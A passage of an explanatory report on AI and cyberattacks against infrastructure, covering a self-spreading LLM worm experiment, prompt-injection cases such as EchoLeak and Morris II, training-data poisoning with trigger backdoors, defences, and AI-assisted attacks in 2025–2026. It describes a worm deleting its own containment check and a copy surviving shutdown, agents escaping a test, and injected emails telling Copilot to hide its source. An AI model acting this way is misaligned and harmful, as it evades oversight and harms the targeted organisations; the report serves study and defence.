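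Small models tend to lose track of long tasks, so the researchers wrote software that divides the work into stages. The worm first looks for machines and examines one of them. It then tries to break in, gain administrator privileges and start a copy of itself. Within each stage, separate calls to the model propose a plan, compare it with what has already failed, choose an action and record the result. The software checks that a stage has succeeded before the worm moves on. It also looks up published information about flaws to fill gaps in a small model's knowledge. The copies share any passwords they find and avoid attacking the same machine at the same time.

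| Stage | Average per run, on 33 machines | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flaw | 31.3 flaws | 82% of attempts |
| Gained administrator control | 23.1 machines | 44% of attempts |
| Started a working copy of itself | 20.4 machines | 88% of machines it controlled |

The paper gives the second result, 23.1 machines, as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 is 70% of the network's 33 machines. The 73.8% matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws identified. The paper's figure for copies, 61.8%, is a percentage of all 33 machines.

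Most attempts to take control failed. In two-thirds of the failures, the worm had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable technique but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as misplacing a quotation mark. It then tried again, often from a different infected machine. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, since some machines were hard for every copy of the worm to take over, but repetition clearly helped.

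Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. When given the published advisories, the worm took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Its maker would not have to write a new exploit each time a flaw became public.

The experiment doesn't give a reproduction number. In an average run, the worm spread from one machine to 20.4 others, or 0.95 new infections for each of the 21.4 infected machines. But this figure is always just under 1 once an outbreak has run its course, however quickly it grew. The early growth is more informative. The number of infected machines rose in roughly a straight line instead of doubling repeatedly, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network. WannaCry spread around the world within about a day because it could replay one exploit without any reasoning between infections.

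The worm would probably be harder to switch off than WannaCry. The researchers had given it a check meant to stop it from running outside the laboratory, but on some machines the check wrongly stopped new copies from starting. Several times, the worm found the file responsible, removed the check and tried again. It did not get past the outer barriers, which ran on the host computers, out of its reach.

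In one further run, which Guan and colleagues left out of their results, they had accidentally included the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords, shared them among its copies and spread much faster. After 80 hours, the researchers shut down the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and reinfected the network. A company cleaning up after such a worm would have to find every copy and change every stolen password, or risk reinfection.

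### What the experiment made easy

The researchers planted at least one exploitable flaw on every machine, whereas on a real network the worm would spend much of its time attacking machines it couldn't break into. Every machine could also reach every other, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and no security team was watching. These conditions all raise the reproduction number.

Guan and colleagues left concealment out of the worm to make their work less useful to criminals. The worm used unusual network ports and logged in to one machine after another with the same passwords, which monitoring software could look for. An attacker could tell the model to hide its activity, but the experiment doesn't show how well such a small model would do it.

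The worm also had a reliable supply of computing power in the 15 main runs, where its model ran on a shared pool of 30 laboratory GPUs. It is designed to install the model on any infected machine with a suitable GPU, so that copies on other machines can send their queries there. The researchers tested this step separately, giving the worm administrator passwords for the machines. It got the model running and started a copy of itself in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The main runs therefore show that the worm can spread while it has GPUs, but neither they nor the separate test measured how fast it would spread if it had to capture all its own computing power.

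The fixed pool of GPUs may partly explain the straight-line growth, because it limits how many attacks can run at once, however many machines the worm has infected. For growth to keep accelerating, a worm like this would need a reproduction number above 1 for GPUs as well as for machines, meaning that each captured GPU would have to lead to the capture of more than one other.

### Networks with decoys and defenders

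In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of which were decoys that led nowhere. They divided the networks into segments, so an agent had to take over a machine in one segment to reach the next. Some networks had antivirus software, and some had an AI defender that reacted to suspicious activity.

The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the Codex coding agent, completed 31.7% of the tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a downloadable model, completed 12.2%. The agents wasted many steps on decoys, set off traps and left warnings in the logs. In one case, they broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have taken them further. They were better at handling antivirus software, and when it deleted their code, they could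 rewrite it and get back in.

These scores are much lower than the worm's, but the agents had only two hours for each task, while the worm had a week. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, GPT-5.5's score rose to 43.9%, and a worm gets many more than three attempts.

Newer models have done far better on the AI Security Institute's (AISI) network tests. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second test, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. In both tests, the model began with access to the network. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a better-protected network, Zero Energy, on every attempt. Geo News' *OpenAI models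 crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI.

Zero Energy had no active defenders, though, who can make a large difference. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. On a simulated military network, the attacker took all 16 machines without the defender and none with it. On a company network, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and nearly halved the number of machines it took, but didn't keep it out.

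A smaller defending model detected the attacker on the company network ten times sooner than the larger one, but it never changed the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. The study comes from companies that sell AI security tools and practice networks, so they have an interest in showing that AI defenders work, though they did publish this failure.

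The agents in all these tests worked from the attacker's computer and did not have to copy themselves. The tests measure how far an agent can get through a network, which is only part of what a worm has to do.

### From office computers to industrial equipment

A worm that spread from a utility's office network to its industrial control systems could do physical damage, but it would need a plan for attacking them. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a study of whether AI models can plan such attacks, published by the security company Frenos in October 2026. The models received information about a target, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and had to work out the steps to achieve a given aim. They did not carry out any attacks.

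Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. Among downloadable models, the best from outside the United States reached 36.2% and the best American one reached 5.2%. Frenos sells security for industrial systems and did not name the models, so outsiders can't check the ranking or tell why supposedly similar models had such different results. A plan that works on paper can also fail on real equipment, for instance if the documents are out of date.

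An unsuccessful attack may still interrupt a service, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands. This is a particular danger with a worm that keeps trying different approaches, since its maker may not know it has reached a water plant.

### Worms that need no AI once released

AI can also help people write conventional worms. Researchers at the security company Calif used AI models to help build one that could take over accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The worm could read users' private messages and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything, according to a New York Times report cited in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026).

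A worm like this can spread much faster than the one Guan and colleagues built because it doesn't have to stop and plan, and it doesn't need stolen GPUs. WeChat's more than a billion users all use the same service, so one method of attack can work on a great many of them. As with WannaCry, a single fix can stop the worm, and the company that runs the app can send that fix to everyone. But if the flaw is a zero-day, the company can't start writing the fix until it learns of the attack. The better AI gets at finding flaws in widely used programs, the more worms of this kind attackers could make.

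A third kind of attack spreads through text prompts that make AI assistants pass them on. It targets the assistants rather than the machines they run on.

### Could agents take over the internet?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down in an essay published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. A botnet is a large group of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He was reasoning from an incident that summer, in which OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

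Amodei worried that this might become possible between March and September 2027. He gave few details of how it would happen. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between the concept and reality.

Other critics gave specific reasons. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, a phone security company, told Sabin that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, so taking it all over would be nearly impossible and very expensive. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of computing. An ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its machines, but AI agents depend on a model, which Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the attacker rents a commercial model, the company that owns it can notice and cut off access. If the attacker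 uses a downloadable one, somebody has to pay for the GPUs.

The worm experiment partly addresses each objection. The worm moved between Linux, Windows and small devices, so a mixture of systems is a weaker barrier than it was against WannaCry. But all 33 machines were on one open network, so the worm never had to get from one organisation to another, past firewalls and through equipment it could not reach directly.

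Guan and colleagues argue that a worm running on stolen GPUs costs the attacker nothing for each new infection, and that no AI company can cut it off. But the worm still needs enough GPUs, and the experiment allows a rough estimate of how many. The worm had the equivalent of two GPUs per run (30 GPUs for 15 runs) and reached half of the 33 machines in five days, or about 1.65 machines a day for each GPU. At that rate, infecting 8.5 million computers, the number CrowdStrike's faulty file reached in 78 minutes, would take more than 700,000 GPUs running for a week.

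Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, and that most of them could run the worm's model. But many belong to cloud companies, which bill customers by the hour and would probably notice unauthorised use of hundreds of thousands of chips. A small hospital may have no suitable GPU at all, so a copy of the worm there would have to keep contacting a machine elsewhere, and the hospital could block that connection. The need for GPUs therefore limits the worm less than Lee suggested, but it is still a limit. The number of chips the worm needs will fall as models become more efficient and make fewer mistakes.

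How soon that happens depends mainly on downloadable models, since a worm can't carry a model that only its owner can run. On AISI's network tests, these models were about seven months behind the leading ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI considers this weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has only a few test networks. If the gap stays the same, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on Zero Energy by the summer of 2027, within the period Amodei named. But the strongest downloadable models are generally too large for one GPU, so a worm that used them could run on fewer machines.

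A literal takeover of the entire internet by autumn 2027 looks very unlikely, since no experiment has shown an AI worm sustaining itself on stolen GPUs across many defended networks. But Amodei's estimate of the damage doesn't depend on reaching every machine. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. The variety of networks that Dhamani described gives little protection against this, because very different organisations install updates from the same suppliers. Agents that gained control of a supplier's update channel could reach its customers without needing a GPU on each network or a separate plan for each machine.

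## How can the AI systems inside infrastructure be attacked?

The worm that Guan and colleagues built used an AI model to attack ordinary computers. Attackers can also target the AI assistants that hospitals and companies use, and prompt injection may let them control an assistant without breaking into any computer.

### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

When a receptionist asks an AI assistant to summarise an email, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the receptionist's request and the email into one long text, and the model bases its answer on all of it. Labels show where each part came from, and developers train models to follow the user's instructions rather than any in the email. But that training only makes the model less likely to obey instructions in the email. The model has no equivalent of the processor's barrier between user mode and kernel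 mode, which blocks a forbidden action every time.

Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into the surname box of a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from whatever was typed in the box. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that prompt injection has no equally reliable remedy, because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check. A supplier's email may also contain legitimate requests, such as "please confirm by Friday", so the software can't just delete everything that looks like an instruction.

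Suppose a supplier emails a hospital to say that paper towels will arrive on Tuesday. At the bottom, the supplier instructs any AI assistant summarising the email to recommend its new hand soap. When the receptionist asks for a summary, the assistant mentions the delivery and recommends the soap. This is a harmless prompt injection. The harm a malicious one could do depends on what the hospital has allowed the assistant to do.

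| The assistant's permissions | What an injected line could cause |
|---|---|
| Read this email and summarise it | A misleading summary |
| Also search the hospital's files | A summary containing private information, which only the receptionist sees |
| Also send messages or load outside web pages | Private information reaching the attacker |
| Also place orders and change appointments | Unwanted purchases and cancelled visits |

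To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an assistant that can read outsiders' text, access private information and send that information out. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Many useful assistants have all three abilities because people want help with work that requires them.

Attackers can also target assistants that keep notes between conversations, where an injected line may do nothing until weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an experiment in which attackers planted false memories just by asking an agent questions, and 98.2% of the attempts to plant them worked. Someone investigating the eventual harm might find nothing suspicious in that day's messages. Among the 116 papers surveyed, Chu found no standard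 test for attacks that build up across sessions, so it is hard to know whether defences against them are improving.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential data. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. To answer a question, it could search any email or file that its user could read.

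The attacker only had to send an email to an employee. Later, when the employee asked Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot might retrieve the attacker's email along with the company's own documents. If it did, it followed hidden instructions in the email to put the most sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

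The researchers got around each of Microsoft's safeguards against this. A classifier checked for injected instructions, but the email was worded like a normal request to a person. Another filter removed links to outside websites but missed one way of writing them. A third safeguard allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from elsewhere. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee could not tell from the answer where the trouble had come from.

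Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from a working commercial product. Researchers carried out that extraction, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the public announcement, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw had affected all Copilot users, but the fix reached them without the long wait that owners of faulty firmware face.

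A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that attacks using the flaw succeeded every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have seen the data leave.

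### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of its internal AI tools to reach employees' computers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

The thieves first got in by deceiving a software engineer at Binance who was looking for a new job. In September, the engineer interviewed with a fictitious company and downloaded a test assignment containing malware onto a work computer. On 20 October, the thieves used this computer and the AI tool to take over the machines of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. One of those machines held a credential for installing new software on the wallet system. Nine days later, the thieves used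 that credential to start the theft, as Muncaster (2026) recounts in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

Binance reported that the tool was "compromised" but didn't explain how the attackers used it. They may equally have injected instructions or typed requests from the engineer's computer, which would have looked genuine. Wide permissions make an assistant dangerous in either case, because whoever takes over a user's account can have the assistant do anything it is allowed to do for that user. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This suggests that the old controls were too weak, though a company might rebuild any tool that an intruder had accessed.

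Ori Segal, who runs a company that detects suspicious activity in video calls, considers the victim's AI tool the only new element in the Binance hack. He argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the fake job, the malicious file and the stolen credentials needed no AI model. The hack shows that an AI tool can help an intruder move between computers, but we can't tell how well the thieves would have done without one.

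The case partly fits a forecast by Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). She expected attackers to manipulate the information given to autonomous systems so that the systems would do harm while working exactly as designed. EchoLeak fits better, because Copilot searched and answered much as Microsoft had built it to.

### Poisoning a model before anyone uses it

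Prompt injection changes a model's input while it is in use. In data poisoning, an attacker instead tries to change the model itself by putting harmful text into its training data, much as the npm attackers put malicious code into packages that developers would build on. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of its training text. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning one would have taken an enormous number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

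The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each contained a normal passage, then a trigger phrase, then random words. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it. The largest model learned this even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

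*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) infers that poisoning may become easier as models grow, because the attacker's work stays the same while the amount of training text increases. That would follow if every poisoned page had the same chance of being included. But Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the experiment, says that attackers' main difficulty was already getting their text into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

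Gibberish is also easy to teach, since any random words will do. A model that quietly added a flaw to a program, or gave a doctor the wrong dose for one particular drug, would have to stay fluent while being wrong in a specific way. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make models write backdoored code or disregard their safety rules. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for models with far more than 13 billion parameters.

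Further training may weaken a backdoor that an attacker has planted. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they continued training it on clean text, the trigger gradually worked less often, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier training data.

The researchers did get a more harmful result in fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which developers teach a model how to behave. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger followed them. Success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, however many clean ones there were. But an attacker can't poison fine-tuning data by publishing a web page. The data often comes from contractors, so the attacker might have to infiltrate one, and the researchers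 say nobody has closely studied how practical that is.

An attacker who knew the trigger could put it in an email to a hospital and make the hospital's AI assistant produce gibberish in any task that included that email. Staff would notice at once and could work without the assistant. A planted behaviour that sounded sensible would be far more dangerous, but we can infer little from the 250-document result about how hard it is to create.

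### Do shared models fail together?

If thousands of organisations use the same model, a prompt injection that works at one may work at the others. Switching to a different model may not help much. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used small downloadable models to find strings of characters that overcame safety training. When they tried the strings on commercial models whose workings they could not see, the attacks worked on GPT-3.5 in most cases and on GPT-4 in about half, but on Claude 2 in only about 2%.

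In those attacks, the user was trying to make a model break its rules. A public competition in 2025 also included instructions hidden in material that an agent would read, which is closer to the danger a hospital faces. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers' paper, reports that successful attacks often worked on other models too, and that larger or more capable models weren't reliably safer.

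Shared weaknesses of this kind could produce common-cause failures, though less uniform ones than CrowdStrike's faulty file did. A model may follow an injected instruction one time and ignore it the next, and the rest of the prompt differs between organisations. Suppose an attacker sent an email to all 3,700 hospitals that Epic says it reaches, and each had an AI assistant reading its mail. If the email took control of 5% of the assistants, the attack would succeed at about 185 hospitals. Sending 3,700 emails costs almost nothing, so an unreliable attack can still be worthwhile.

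An injected prompt can also spread by itself. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) designed a prompt that makes an email assistant copy the prompt into the emails it writes, along with private information from the user's mailbox. The recipient's assistant stores the email and copies the prompt again when it later retrieves that email to help with another reply. The researchers named the worm Morris II, after one of the first internet worms, and tested it on simulated email assistants that used models from Google, OpenAI and others.

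This worm needs no stolen passwords or GPUs because it uses each victim's own assistant to spread. It can spread only if that assistant sends messages automatically and the recipient's assistant both retrieves the message and obeys it. Requiring a person to read each message before it goes out could bring the worm's reproduction number below 1. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that caught every copy in their tests and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless messages. At a company handling 100,000 messages a day, that would be 1,500 false alarms.

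### Deceiving the people

An attacker who cannot fool the AI assistant can use AI to try to fool an employee instead. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested AI-written phishing emails, which trick people into opening a link or giving up a password, on 101 volunteers. Their AI system searched the web for information about each person and wrote an email based on what it found. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked on the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% for AI emails that a person had improved and 12% for a generic phishing email.

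Each group had only about 25 people, too few to distinguish among the top three, but the gap between them and the generic email is large. The volunteers had signed up for a study, the models were from 2024, and the study measured clicks, which are less serious than handing over a password. Criminals have long been able to write convincing personal emails, but the research took time, so they saved them for valuable targets. The main change is that AI can do this research for ordinary employees, such as receptionists, across a whole country.

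Training employees to spot such messages has limits. Segal points out that a real coding interview also involves downloading and running unfamiliar files, so the engineer at Binance had no reliable warning sign. Segal recommends running such files on a disposable virtual machine, where malware can do little harm. An employee who has interviewed elsewhere has a reason not to report a suspicious file, so Segal suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who does.

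### Which defences hold up

Filters are the easiest defence to add because they need no change to the assistant, and they stop crude attacks. But developers often test them on a fixed collection of old attacks, while a real attacker can rewrite an attack that fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks. In the original reported tests, most of the defences had let almost no attacks through, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

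Developers also train the models themselves to ignore injected instructions. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the results depended heavily on the setting. When the model was writing code in a restricted environment, no attack succeeded, even after 200 attempts. When it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the model must have resisted some kinds of attack consistently. Newer models may do better, but an assistant that reads thousands of outsiders' emails gives an attacker many chances, so it can be at risk even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed.

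A more reliable approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts facts from emails and documents but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and applies fixed rules based on that source before each action. For example, it might refuse to send a patient's record to an address that came from an outsider's email.

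In the hospital example, the first model would plan to find the supplier's email, extract the delivery date and show it to the receptionist. The line about soap could not add a step to that plan, and rewording it would not change that. The supplier could still give a false date, because the system cannot check whether the facts in an email are true.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without it. The loss is modest, but some jobs don't fit the design. For example, if the receptionist asks the assistant to do whatever the supplier's email requests, the plan has to come from the email. Somebody also has to write the rules, which must be strict enough to keep data from leaking but not so strict that they interrupt ordinary work.

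Limiting an assistant's permissions helps even when every other defence fails, because it can't leak patient records it can't reach. Reddy and Gujral recommend this, and they report that Microsoft's fixes included options to stop Copilot from drawing on outside emails in some situations. Copilot then misses any useful information in those emails. Hospitals buy assistants to save staff time, so they will be under pressure to grant more permissions over the years.

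The last common defence is to ask a person before the assistant acts, but this works badly when the requests are frequent. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but someone who clicks "yes" all day may miss a harmful one. The person also needs to see what the assistant will actually do. The EchoLeak email contained instructions for Copilot to hide where its answer had come from, and an assistant under an attacker's control could describe a harmful action as routine. Approval gives more protection if the hospital requires it only for a few serious actions, such as cancelling a day's appointments, and has ordinary software display the exact change instead of the assistant's description.

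## What have attackers done with AI so far?

The prompt injections that made Copilot leak data were researchers' demonstrations. Attackers have more often used AI to break into ordinary computers. At first, AI mainly helped them prepare. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that in the last three months of 2025, attackers used AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware more productively. In the same period, Anthropic reported a campaign in which AI had carried out most of the attack.

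### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers, who Anthropic believed worked for the Chinese state, broke into a small number of them.

The attackers chose the targets and built software that divided each break-in into small technical jobs. They told Claude that it was doing authorised security testing, and each job looked harmless by itself. Claude examined the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it copied. People stepped in at a few points, such as when deciding whether to move from examining a network to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

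That figure measures the amount of work, so it may understate how much the few human decisions mattered. The attackers also had to check the model's results, because it listed passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret.

Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing so little evidence. Companies that investigate attacks normally share technical traces, such as the network addresses the attackers used, so that others can search their own systems for them. Anthropic shared almost none and named no victims, so outsiders couldn't look for the same intruders or test its estimate of 80 to 90%. Some critics also pointed out that Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful. Attacks that governments and other companies reported in 2026 make Anthropic's account more believable, but they can't confirm the estimate.

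### The attacks of 2026

On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, an attack in which AI handled everything from examining the target to encrypting its data for ransom. *Voici JADEPUFFER, le ransomware qui n'a plus besoin d'humain* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that no human operator took part at any stage, though somebody presumably built and launched the system. *Ransomware & IA* (Marchive, 2026) describes other extortionists using AI to conduct attacks and to get more value from stolen data.

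That summer, attackers also interfered with American water systems. They affected the water pressure in some towns, and officials issued precautionary boil-water notices. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports a warning from US officials that hackers were using an AI-generated script to exploit a device that had played a key role in these attacks. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain such a device or study its manuals. Writing a script is a much smaller role than Claude had in 2025, because a person can then run the script without AI.

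At about the same time, hackers backed by Iran broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days, according to The Telegraph. The country's wider power supply was unaffected. Mueller had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American and British cases. As of late August, nobody had disclosed the type of plant or which devices the hackers had reached. Sabin gives no evidence that they used AI in the British attack.

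By autumn, many attackers were using ready-made frameworks that connect an AI model to hacking tools. The operator sets a goal, and the framework splits it into steps, runs the tools and uses the results to choose the next step, often against many targets at once. The best known is ARTEX, a free security-testing tool released in July. Attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). ARTEX disappeared from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. Of the 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by late November, 7,596 first appeared after 8 October. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers.

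Microsoft found that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in a supply-chain attack through ConnectWise, whose software IT companies use to manage their customers' computers. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. They also took over the identities of ConnectWise applications that customers' systems already trusted. CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a campaign by Vapor Panda, another group based in China, against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. Vapor Panda planted malware at nine of them.

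Switzerland has confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. The director of the Swiss cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, gave these figures in an interview on 26 November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Two days earlier, the agency's notice *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* said that every attack it knew of had succeeded, and the agency has not explained the change. The notice describes agents that use easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities, and switch to another known method when a defence stops them.

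The success rate of four out of five is unreliable because the Swiss victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation that fends off an attack has less reason to report it than one that has to clean up afterwards. Vapor Panda's much lower rate may be closer to what these tools usually achieve, although the attackers may have entered some networks without planting malware.

*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes a six-agent framework that Italy's cybersecurity agency observed. One agent assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while the other five gathered information, mapped targets, found vulnerabilities, broke in and kept access. The framework's built-in instructions presented hacking tasks as practice exercises, much as the attackers had done with Claude in 2025. The agents sometimes wrote new malware during the attack to get past security tools.

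Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). Some of the attacks interrupted online services, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later.

American agencies followed in December with warnings that gave few details. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. CISA would not tell Greig how many federal agencies the attackers had breached (*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). Otto links the frameworks to recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance tests. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence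 to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned, without naming victims, of campaigns since at least October against several infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement.

| Attack | Source | What AI did | What people did | Effect on services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, 2025 | Anthropic | An estimated 80 to 90% of the work | Chose targets, approved main steps, checked results | None reported |
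| JadePuffer, reported July 2026 | Baba Aissa | Every stage of the attack | Nothing during the attack | Encrypted data |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | Sabin | Generated an exploitation script | Probably most of the rest | Pressure changes and boil-water notices |
| ConnectWise customers, reported October 2026 | The Hacker News | Tried logins and entered cloud systems | Chose targets and oversaw the agents | None reported |
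| Vapor Panda's targets, October 2026 | The Hacker News | Automated parts of the intrusions | Chose targets and oversaw the agents | None reported |
| Five Swiss organisations, November 2026 | The Hacker News | Found weaknesses and carried out attacks | Not known | No major disruption |
| British organisations, since September 2026 | The Hacker News | Searched for and exploited known weaknesses | Not known | Some online services went down |

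### Telling whether AI took part

Investigators usually see only what reaches the victim, such as login attempts, commands and files, and rarely the software that produced it. The FBI therefore lists indirect signs of an AI agent, including very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords. But ordinary scripts are also fast, and a skilled person also adjusts failed requests. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in files or in the labels on its network requests, but attackers can change these traces.

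The British agency says current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, in a post quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers who use AI more quietly are probably missing from the counts.

An AI company can see what attackers ask a model to do only if they use one of its own models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It could not have seen anyone running a downloadable model on their own computers, and the NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models". A ban also doesn't prove that the account's owner broke into anything.

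A zero-day loses much of its value once an attack reveals it, so a state that had found many with AI might keep them secret and save them for a war. There is no public proof that any state is doing this, but we would expect to see little sign of it if one were.

People also suspect AI when there may have been no attack. In mid-November, computer systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within a week. Wilson (2026) says in the Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here* that these failures added to a sense of "AI-induced chaos". Officials attributed most of that month's disruptions to technical faults, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, though the Department of Agriculture did report a security incident.

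### Speed, volume, novelty and physical harm

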